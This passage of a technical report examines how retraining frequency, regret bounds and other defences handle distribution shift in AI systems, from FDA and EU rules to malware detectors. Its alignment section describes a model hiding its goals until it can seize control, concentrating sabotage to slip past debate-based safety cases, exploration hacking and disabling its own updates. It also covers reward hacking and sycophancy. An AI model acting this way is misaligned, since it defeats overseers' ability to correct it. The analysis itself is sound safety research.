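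Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent) had one. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that have not been identified. Some manufacturers may also not intend to retrain their models.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate generative AI, which produces text or images. As of June 2026, it did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August it published a discussion paper, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. A manufacturer may build its device on a language model that another company updates on its own schedule. The manufacturer can hardly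 describe such updates in advance, so the FDA asked how they should be detected and evaluated. For changes in general, the options range from internal records to FDA approval before each change, and include change control plans.

The paper is not binding, and the public could comment on it until 19 October. That month the FDA also made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It plans to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives in the same period.

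### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring and education, and requires providers of systems for these uses to show in a *conformity assessment* that the systems meet the rules. A *substantial modification* legally turns a system into a new one, which needs a new assessment.

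*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm or performance of systems that keep learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

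It can be unclear whether routine retraining requires a new assessment. CERRE imagines an employer that regularly retrains a system for ranking job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Whether the employer needs a new assessment depends largely on what the original one covered, so providers have a reason to define its scope broadly. They can't predict exactly how retraining will change a deep learning model, but they can commit to tests that every new version must pass and limits it must stay within.

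These rules do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. Most high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

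Assessing each system separately can also miss problems caused by how systems interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second model's alarm threshold depends on the first model's risk scores. The first model's maker retrains it on data from more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the second model may raise alarms less reliably even though nobody has changed it.

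## The alignment argument: retraining before mistakes add up

In AI alignment, frequent retraining is meant to do more than keep a system accurate. If developers can correct an AI system soon after it starts to misbehave, they may not need to foresee every situation in which it might. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, set out this argument in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). The argument applies only where a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm, and most objections are that this would rarely be true of a powerful AI.

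### The low-stakes setting

In a *low-stakes setting*, only a system's average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. The shop changes its returns policy, and the assistant starts handling refunds badly, which costs the shop a few dollars per bad reply. Without anyone having had to predict the new emails, staff score the new replies, developers retrain the assistant on them, and its answers improve. The shop loses some money in the meantime.

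Christiano concludes that distribution shift is no longer a separate problem in this setting, because developers can train on whatever inputs arrive. The main remaining problem is to find a good training objective, a way of scoring decisions that rewards what people really want. Researchers call this problem *outer alignment* and usually contrast it with *inner alignment*, which is making sure the model still pursues the objective in unfamiliar situations.

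The assumption is demanding because it requires AI systems to be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, retraining has to change their behaviour before they do anything irreversible.

### What the regret bound promises

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. Developers can use all the data up to decision t to train the model that makes decision t + k.
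- ρ is the most that any one decision can matter. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and makes aligned decisions from then on. No two outputs at the same step differ in U_t by more than ρ.

The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most O(ρk√T), where the O notation omits a constant factor. The largest possible shortfall is ρT, so if the constant is 1, the bound is k/√T times that maximum.

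The table uses T = 1,000,000. The last two columns give the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee for convex losses, again without constants.

| Latency k | Christiano's target, ρk√T | Share of maximum | Best rate, ρ√(kT) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000ρ | 0.1% | 1,000ρ | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10,000ρ | 1% | 3,162ρ | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000ρ | 100% | 31,623ρ | 3.2% |

With a latency of 1,000, a system could meet the target by making the worst choice every time, so the target doesn't constrain it. With a latency of 10, the system can lose at most 1 percent of the maximum.

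The best rate comes from research on delayed feedback, which *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) summarises and extends. If every result arrives d rounds late, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is of order √(T(d + 1)), and d + 1 is Christiano's k. One way to achieve this is to run k separate learners in turn, so that each makes every k-th decision. The result of a learner's last decision then arrives before its next turn. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has regret of order √(T/k), so their total regret is of order k√(T/k) = √(kT). For convex losses, Christiano's target is therefore looser than necessary, and slow retraining increases regret less than his formula suggests.

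Some results arrive extremely late. Suppose an algorithm makes a million decisions, and the results of the first 100 each arrive 900,000 rounds late. These delays total 90 million, and their square root, about 9,500, is added to the bound. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that an algorithm can skip such results, which lowers their contribution to about 100. Skipping them is acceptable only because no single decision can cause a loss greater than ρ.

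These rates also assume that the learner finds out how a slightly different decision would have scored. An email assistant usually gets a score only for the reply it sent. With such feedback, Ryabchenko and colleagues' bound includes a term of T^(3/4) times the square root of the number of adjustable values. With a million decisions and 1,000 adjustable values, that term alone equals the maximum total loss, and it would be far larger for a large neural network, which has billions of weights. The bound applies to particular algorithms, so others may do better.

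Because k counts decisions, it can be large even when the operating window is short. Suppose a popular chatbot makes a million decisions a day and its newest training data are at most a day old. Then k is a million, and Christiano's target stays vacuous until T exceeds k², which takes about 2,700 years. The √(kT) rate falls to 1 percent of the maximum after about 27 years. Both figures are for the worst case, and a real chatbot would probably adapt much faster. But running many copies of a model at once increases the number of decisions it makes before anyone can correct it.

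### How single decisions add up to the total loss

Christiano's proof outline takes k = 1. Write y_t for the system's actual output at step t and y*_t for the output of an aligned model with similar abilities. The outline depends on one identity,

U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t).

Both sides describe the same future, in which the system outputs y_t and then makes aligned decisions from step t + 1 onwards.

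Suppose that aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The system's first decision lowers the value of the future to 98, even if every later decision is aligned. Its second lowers the value to 97, and its third does no harm. The three losses are 2, 1 and 0, and they add up to 3, the difference between 100 and the 97 that the system achieves. In general,

total shortfall = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

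A decision's delayed effects therefore count against that decision. If the assistant promises a customer a refund that the shop has to pay next month, the cost counts against the decision to promise it. In principle, developers can then train the system one decision at a time, with U_t as the objective.

The next step is to bound the sum. For *stochastic gradient descent*, which takes a small downhill step after each example, the standard bound on regret with a convex loss and a fixed target is

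D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where η is the step size, D the distance from the starting weights to the target, and G a limit on the slope of the loss. Small steps take a long time to cover the distance, and large steps overreact to individual examples. The best compromise, η = D/(G√T), gives a regret of DG√T, which is where the √T in Christiano's target comes from.

### What remains conjecture for neural networks

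The identity holds for any model because it is algebra. The √T bound holds for convex losses and a fixed target, but neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar bound for neural networks, but no proof.

Training may fail to find the best weights, but he argues that this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. The trained model only has to do as well as the best aligned model that training can find. Anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method already has to show that finding the aligned model is not much harder than finding the unaligned one, and the regret argument requires little more.

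The aligned model used for comparison also changes as the system learns, because it has to match the system's abilities. Christiano expects similar methods to cover this case, and suggests comparing the system with the single most capable aligned model from the end of training instead. No one can calculate U_t exactly, because some decisions turn out to be right or wrong only years later. Developers would have to settle for a system that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

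In 2021, Christiano thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this picture, and said he would change his mind if the evidence changed. Dohare and colleagues found a loss of plasticity, which is a reason for some doubt because a √T bound implies the opposite. But they were able to prevent it, so their experiment is stronger evidence against plain gradient descent over very long periods than against online training in general.

 

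A system can match the best fixed model and still do badly if no fixed model does well throughout. Besbes and colleagues' proof also implies that no method can fully keep up with change that never slows. Retraining therefore removes the need to foresee shifts only if a single model could handle all of them, for instance by reading the shop's current returns policy before each reply.

### When the training signal is wrong

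Christiano's target assumes a perfect objective. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, extend it to an imperfect one. If the system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases when training has succeeded, the bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

With k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the first term is 1 percent of the maximum loss after a million decisions, and the second is 0.1 percent. After ten billion decisions, the first is only 0.01 percent, but the second is still 0.1 percent. More retraining cannot reduce the second term, because the developers are training the model towards the mistakes.

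A shift can also raise ε′. Retraining lets the model practise in a new field before anyone relies on its ability to generalise, but the people or programs that score it must judge its decisions there correctly. Suppose overseers misjudge one in 1,000 short computer programs but one in 20 designs for scientific experiments. When the system moves from programs to experiments, the lower limit on its average loss rises from 0.1 to 5 percent of the maximum. Faster retraining brings the loss to that limit sooner but does not lower the limit. Scoring can also fail in familiar work, as it did when Cursor's coding model learned to exploit its rewards.

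Buhl and colleagues hope to improve the signal through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. They apply it to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Developers use debate to evaluate every action, and they retrain the agent every k steps. The company uses the paper only if it passes several further debates in a row.

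The design is meant to make the setting low-stakes. Suppose sabotaging a paper without detection requires at least 30 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.001. It would take 10 bad actions per run on average. If errors were independent, about one run in four million would contain 30 or more.

But a model that sabotaged research deliberately would not spread its errors at random. It could keep the same average by making 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. The calculation therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, and a bound on average behaviour doesn't provide one. The resets help by stopping the agent from carrying a plan from one run to the next, provided it can't interfere with them.

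Buhl and colleagues do not think developers can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One major gap is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They also note that online training may make the agent more capable, in which case it could commit sabotage in fewer actions than when the company assessed the risk.

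### Irreversible harm

A shorter window lowers k but leaves ρ unchanged. If the worst email reply costs the shop $50 (ρ) and the assistant sends 1,000 replies (k) before developers can correct it, the shop can lose at most ρk = $50,000. If the assistant also controls the shop's bank account, one decision could bankrupt the business, even if developers retrained it after every decision.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most online learning algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Their guarantees allow any number of mistakes as long as the average regret falls to zero.

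Plaut and colleagues instead score each decision by the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the chance of getting through all T decisions safely. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99999 per decision looks almost perfect on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million decisions is about 0.0045 percent.

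In their model, the system can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The system can do better under two conditions. The mentor must follow a rule from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ must add at most L‖x − x′‖ to the risk in situation x, for some constant L. The system can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of decisions T grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both approach zero.

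*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same rule. It also considers replacing the product with a sum, which suits irreversible damage that accumulates gradually.

Unlike retraining, which can only respond to a disaster, asking for help can prevent the first one. But this only works if the mentor answers in time and the measure of similarity captures what makes a situation dangerous. For example, two payment requests can look almost identical even though one contains a thief's account number.

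### A model that waits for its chance

A model might behave well only because it would not yet gain from misbehaving. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, notes that a deployed AI may get opportunities it never had in training to disempower people and take control of resources. If it is seeking reward, or some other goal that power would serve, it could behave well until such an opportunity came.

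The arrival of such an opportunity is a distribution shift that recent data cannot prepare the model for. Until then, an honest model and one waiting for the opportunity may give the same answers to every input. If so, they get the same score on the training objective, and retraining need not favour the honest one, however often it is repeated. Karnofsky warns that punishing only the misbehaviour that overseers detect could even teach a model to wait until it can misbehave successfully.

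Developers cannot safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take control. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The model has to carry good behaviour over from safe situations to dangerous ones, and if it fails and people lose control, they cannot correct it and try again. As models become more capable, more situations become dangerous, so fewer remain for safe testing.

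Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so. The model also only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and researchers can test an AI on far more safe inputs than they could test a person on.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much continual training helps here. One argument is that it changes very little, because training a model online amounts to training it on the first t − 1 steps and then deploying it at step t. If ordinary training can produce a model with a hidden goal, so can online training. The main difference is that online training is more dangerous, because it takes place in the real world, while ordinary training usually takes place in a closed environment. Developers can retrain the model after a catastrophe,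 but the harm is by definition irreversible.

The main reply is that hidden goals, though just as likely, may be harder to act on. Developers may modify a model under continual training soon after it misbehaves, and this threat is quicker and more obvious to the model than the threat of a shutdown. Defenders of the first argument agree but doubt that delaying misbehaviour is always good, because an early, failed attempt would warn people while they could still recover. A model that expects to be modified might also gamble on a poor opportunity, or look for a way to disable the updates and then pursue its goal freely.

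This exchange doesn't settle whether a shorter window would prompt a model to act early and fail or reward it for waiting. Christiano's low-stakes assumption excludes the dangerous case, because a setting where a model could disable its own training or seize power is not low-stakes.

### Harm in small steps

A low-stakes setting can still end in disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. If people cannot understand what the AI is doing, the situation can still deteriorate one piece at a time.

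His formula allows for this. If each of a million decisions puts at most a millionth of everything people value at risk, then with a perfect objective and k = 10, the bound limits the loss to 1 percent of the total. If overseers wrongly approve harmful decisions in 20 percent of cases, the second term in Buhl and colleagues' bound adds another 20 percentage points. No single decision would look alarming, and retraining would reinforce the harmful ones.

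*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift in agents that keep long-term memories and learn from experience. The drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any step. In one set of simulations, behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though the survey presents this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

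*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's definition, describes a disaster that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. Under his definition, this setting is generally not low-stakes. U_t is defined on the assumption that every later decision is aligned. After 99 preconditions, an aligned system would decline to complete the last one, so little or no value has been lost. The hundredth decision then causes the whole loss, which makes ρ enormous. A team that judged the stakes by the visible harm from each step would wrongly think they were low until the last step.

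### Christiano's defence of the assumption

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He does not claim that the world is low-stakes, but starts with the first problem because he can define it precisely. He argues that solving it would be real progress, and that researchers who get stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem anyway. He also expects a good objective to require some way of finding out what a model knows, which would help detect a model that is only pretending to behave well.

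One alternative to the low-stakes assumption is to assume that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano objects that it is unclear what this means when several reasonable versions of the reward agree on the training data but differ on a new input. The alternative also describes the AI, which researchers are supposed to produce as part of their solution, whereas the low-stakes assumption describes the environment, which is a given part of the problem. If a training method itself creates high stakes, that counts as a failure of the method.

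He admits that the separation is imperfect, because U_t depends partly on the training procedure. The procedure can also affect the real stakes. For example, a company raises ρ when it gives its agent access to customers' accounts so that the agent can learn from real transactions.

A reader's later review, published with the post, goes much further than Christiano and declares the low-stakes problem practically solved. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests otherwise, because the training objective was still faulty even though the company could withdraw the update within days.

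Christiano is now less optimistic about the full problem than such a verdict suggests. According to the summary of an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. With progress that fast, ρ could rise sharply between retrainings.

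### Should deployed models keep learning?

Recent arguments about *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning during use, centre on whether a fixed model is safer. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that it is not, because a fixed model either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. A model that keeps learning could also adapt to new safety rules without training from scratch.

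*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) emphasises the opposite danger, that a model safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it harmful data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of the released version would also stop applying.

Both dangers are real, but they need different remedies. Continual learning lets developers correct a fault quickly, which Christiano's argument depends on. But it also trains the model on whatever its job rewards. A sales agent that learns from closed deals may learn to mislead customers, and developers have less chance to remove examples of this than when they prepare a new version. They could reduce the risk by discarding updates from outputs that a monitor rejects, or by storing what the agent learns as text that people can read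 and delete.

Deploying a series of frozen models, each for a short window, is a compromise, but checking each model before release adds latency. If a three-week check raises the age of the newest training data from one day to 22 days, k rises 22-fold at a steady rate of decisions. Christiano's target becomes 22 times looser, and the best rate for convex losses becomes about 4.7 times looser. The check is still worthwhile if it catches a version that could do irreversible harm, because the regret bound doesn't protect against such harm at any latency.

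## Short windows compared with other defences against distribution shift

Late labels, slow training and release checks delay a retrained model, so teams also use defences that work in the meantime or make retraining less urgent. They can train a model to last longer, adjust it during use, give it current information, or have it decline cases it is likely to get wrong.

### Training a model to last

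*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model for the worst of several groups of data instead of for the average. If L_g(f) is the loss of model f on group g, training looks for the f that minimises

max over g of L_g(f).

Suppose the card company treats each past month as a group. One detector has error rates of 2, 2 and 8 percent in three months, and another has 5 percent in all three. Ordinary training selects the first, which averages 4 percent, while robust training selects the second. If next month is some mixture of the past three, the second detector's error will be 5 percent, but the first's could be as high as 8 percent. The 5 percent guarantee does not cover a scam that appeared in none of the three months.

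*Invariant risk minimisation* trains a model to rely on relationships that hold in every group. The model learns to convert inputs into features for which the same final classifier is best in every month. If bursts of tiny payments indicate fraud all year but gift-card purchases do so only in December, the model should use the bursts and ignore the gift-card purchases. The method needs past groups that differ enough to expose unreliable relationships, and concept drift can still break a relationship that has held in all of them.

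*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 training methods, including these two and ordinary training, on six tasks. The researchers trained models on data from before a cutoff date and tested them on later data, using overlapping stretches of time as the groups. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where the score measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

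| Task | Ordinary, training period | Ordinary, later | Distributionally robust, later | Invariant, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| Hospital readmissions | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| News topics | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Subjects of scientific papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 35.8 |

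Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20 percent, though ordinary training lost between 4 and 18.5 points on these tasks. No method was consistently better than ordinary training. The two robust methods did 3 to 4 points better at predicting deaths, but ordinary training's score there had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. The benchmark is also weak evidence about typical tasks or sudden shifts, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose data that shifted gradually and made models noticeably worse.

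Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, added regular retraining to the comparison. On news articles, a language model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30 percent higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) than one updated every month. They then looked for ways to improve on the most recent version. One was to average the weights of past versions. Another was to continue the recent trend in the weights,

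θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

where θ_t are the latest weights and α sets how far to extrapolate. These methods reuse the versions that regular retraining has already produced, so they add little to its training cost.

None of them consistently beat the latest version, and neither did robust training, invariant training or methods designed to prevent forgetting. Even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose α, the best value was often below 1 or negative, so the last change in the weights was a poor predictor of the next. Shrinking all the latest weights slightly helped on the news tasks but not on the four Wild-Time datasets.

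*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports more encouraging results for modelling change over time. Its method, LoTiC, ranked first in nine of ten tests on real data, and on the school portraits its error was 20.5 to 37.8 percent lower than that of the strongest alternative. A method of this kind needs a trend that continues, so a sudden change could still make it fail.

LoTiC also improved large pretrained models, which suggests that broad pretraining alone does not solve the problem. Pretraining on varied data makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, and pretrained encoders lost accuracy relatively slowly in Holzinger and Colletti's portrait experiment. But a model cannot learn from pretraining about events after its training data end, or about later changes in the correct answer to a familiar input.

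### Adapting without labels

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model's weights during use, based only on the inputs it receives. It does not need a correct answer for each example, unlike incremental updating, which made scheduled retraining almost unnecessary in Dasari's trial.

A well-known method, Tent, adjusts some of the weights to reduce the *entropy* of the model's predictions,

H = −sum over k of p_k · ln(p_k),

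where p_k is the probability that the model gives to answer k. A prediction of 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95 and 5 percent has an entropy of 0.20. Each update therefore makes the model more confident. This can help when fog or a dirty lens makes familiar objects look strange, but if the model is wrong, it becomes more confident in the wrong answer. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists the accumulation of such errors as one of the field's main challenges. Without labels, the model also has no way to learn that one-dollar donations now usually indicate fraud if the donations themselves look the same as before.

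In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested how long such methods keep working. They gave image classifiers streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of distortion slowly turned into another, such as fog into rain. They also used an older, shorter test with abrupt changes. The table gives average accuracy, and its results for the slow changes are from the middle of three difficulty levels.

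| Method | Abrupt changes | Slow changes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA, which skips unreliable and repetitive examples | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which also keeps the weights near their original values | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, which restores the original weights every 1,000 updates | 46.5% | 38.9% |

RDumb uses almost the same updates as ETA, so the difference between 1.1 and 38.9 percent comes largely from the resets. Each update covers 64 images, and the model returns to its original weights every 64,000 images. RDumb therefore has a short operating window but no retraining. This works because a distorted picture of a cat should still be labelled "cat". If concept drift had made the original model wrong, each reset would bring the mistakes back.

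Starting with a better model can improve accuracy more than adaptation does. A different type of network, without adaptation, had 42.0 percent accuracy on the slow changes, which was higher than RDumb achieved with the first network. Compared with that unadapted network, adaptation with resets raised accuracy to 50.2 percent, while EATA lowered it to 38.5 percent.

Resets, like retraining, can follow a fixed schedule or be triggered by signs of drift. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reset the model when its predictions showed signs of harmful drift, and gained 2 to 3 points over fixed resets in nine runs of a million images each. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy falls sharply just after a fixed reset, because the model has to adapt again.

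Choosing a test-time adaptation method is hard before knowing what shift will come. According to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), methods that adjust a network's normalisation layers do well on corrupted images but are less competitive on natural shifts. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, found gains of up to 11.34 percent when classifiers moved from one collection of faces to another. The best method depended on how noisy the new collection was and how much it differed from the original. Occasional labels can make adaptation more stable, and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when to ask for them.

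### Looking up current information

A language model can answer questions about recent events without retraining if it receives the relevant facts along with the question. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds stored entries similar to the question and adds them to the model's context. Someone has to keep the stored entries up to date, and the search has to find the right one.

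*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compares retrieval with two ways of changing the weights. Its test has 506,035 questions with answers about facts that were new or changed in Wikidata, a public database, between February and July 2024. Five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters received them in eight batches. For retrieval, the researchers stored the questions with their answers and gave the model the two closest matches to each question it was asked.

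Retrieval was almost perfectly accurate on the original questions because the store contained them. Its accuracy was 79 percent on reworded questions and 66 percent on questions written in the style of different characters. Its accuracy on older reworded questions fell as the store filled up, and answering took up to twice as long.

Fine-tuning a small set of added weights was less accurate than retrieval, but it did not slow the model down. At that speed, it matched or beat *knowledge editing*, which is meant to change individual facts in the weights. Several editing methods ruined the model within a few hundred updates.

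Retrieval hardly helped with questions that required two facts, such as who makes the device that podcasts are named after. The search found both facts only 10 percent of the time, partly because such questions don't name what links the two facts, in this case the iPod. Even with both facts, the models often failed to combine them. Newer models may be better at combining facts, but they would still need a search that finds both.

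### Keeping a stated error rate accurate

*Adaptive conformal inference* leaves a model's predictions alone and corrects its claims about how reliable they are. Suppose a forecaster gives a range for tomorrow's sales and says that such ranges are right 90 percent of the time. After a shift, they may be right only 70 percent of the time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen or narrow the ranges after each result using

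α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, 0.1 in this example, and err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The setting α_t controls the next range, with lower values giving wider ranges, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so the setting stays level when one forecast in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. If α_t falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

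α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ · sum over t of (α − err_t),

and since the left side is bounded, the average miss rate must approach α. If α_1 is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the two differ by at most 181/T after T forecasts. In the worst case, it takes 18,100 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

This guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving nine infinitely wide ranges for every empty one. Widening the ranges also doesn't improve the underlying forecast.

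Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share-price volatility, using a model that they refitted each day on the latest 1,250 trading days. With a fixed setting, the ranges still missed the true volatility far too often for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges contained it close to 90 percent of the time for all 12 shares tested. Daily retraining alone did not keep the stated error rate accurate, but it worked well when combined with the adaptive ranges.

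Late results weaken the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if each result arrives τ steps after the forecast, the updates split into τ separate sequences, each of which uses only every τ-th result. A delay of 30 steps therefore increases the worst-case wait for one-point accuracy from 18,100 forecasts to about 543,000. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also derives a guarantee that loosens as the maximum delay grows.

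In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the harm from a delay often depended on how long past errors stayed informative. A ten-day delay matters little if errors follow a pattern that lasts for months, but a lot if the pattern changes every few days. According to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), delay can also make the ranges overshoot, because the system issues several more predictions before the effect of a correction is known.

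### Attackers who adapt to each release

A model can also *abstain*, passing a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Abstention requires enough staff to review these cases, and confidence scores that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Distribution shift can make both the scores and the answers less reliable. Malware detection is a hard test of abstention and retraining because attackers want their files to look ordinary.

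Attackers can also test their files against current detectors, often through public scanning services, according to *Trident* (2026). Defenders usually respond by periodically having experts label some of the new files and retraining the detectors on them.

Suppose an attacker needs two days to find a disguise that gets past each new version. With weekly releases, the disguise works for five days out of seven. With releases every three days, it works for one day out of three, and with daily releases each version is replaced before the attacker finds a disguise. But this assumes that each new version blocks the old disguise, and it may not if labels arrive late.

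Defenders can reduce the work of labelling and retraining. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) finds that labelling a well-chosen 10 percent of new files works almost as well as labelling all of them. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares no retraining, periodic retraining and retraining after a drift alarm in 400 experiments. Retraining after an alarm was far more accurate than not retraining, and only slightly less accurate than periodic retraining, while requiring fewer new models. These alarms monitored the files themselves and so did not need labels, unlike the error-based alarms that did poorly in Dasari's trial.

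Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found that regular retraining may not be enough against distribution shift. They trained ten detectors on 67,953 Android apps from 2021, then updated each one every month with labels for 400 new apps. The update methods differed between detectors. The table gives F1 scores for July 2022 to December 2024.

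| Detector | Average F1 | Change per month | Effect of abstaining on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, which learns to classify and abstain together | 43.5 | −0.93 | +0.1 |
| DeepDrebin, a standard neural network | 38.5 | −1.23 | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin with a conformal confidence score | 38.4 | −1.33 | +7.0 |
| TIF, trained to find invariant patterns | 38.3 | −1.20 | −18.1 |
| SecSVM, hardened against manipulation | 26.8 | −1.61 | −4.3 |

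All ten detectors got worse, by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month. At 1.2 points a month, a detector would lose 36 points over 30 months. *TIF* (2025) describes an invariant training method that looks for patterns shared by malware with similar aims, so that new variants harm detection less. Here the detector trained this way declined almost as fast as the standard network, so invariant training added little to monthly updates.

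Herzog and colleagues did not test the same detectors without the monthly updates, so the updates may still have helped. They also ran five of the methods on three older datasets, where F1 mostly held steady or rose, with a mild decline on one. How much F1 declines may therefore depend on the dataset and its labels as well as on the attackers. Standard models also got substantially worse over time on *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps covering 12 years.

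To test abstention, the researchers set a threshold each month to hold back about 400 apps. This lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the 16 confidence scores they tested. The apps held back often included malware that the detector had correctly identified with low confidence, while many errors made with high confidence remained. With one score, the most confident 1 percent of predictions were wrong 16.8 percent of the time, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1 percent. F1 on the remaining apps doesn't count malware that analysts find among the held-back apps, so the whole system could still catch more malware.

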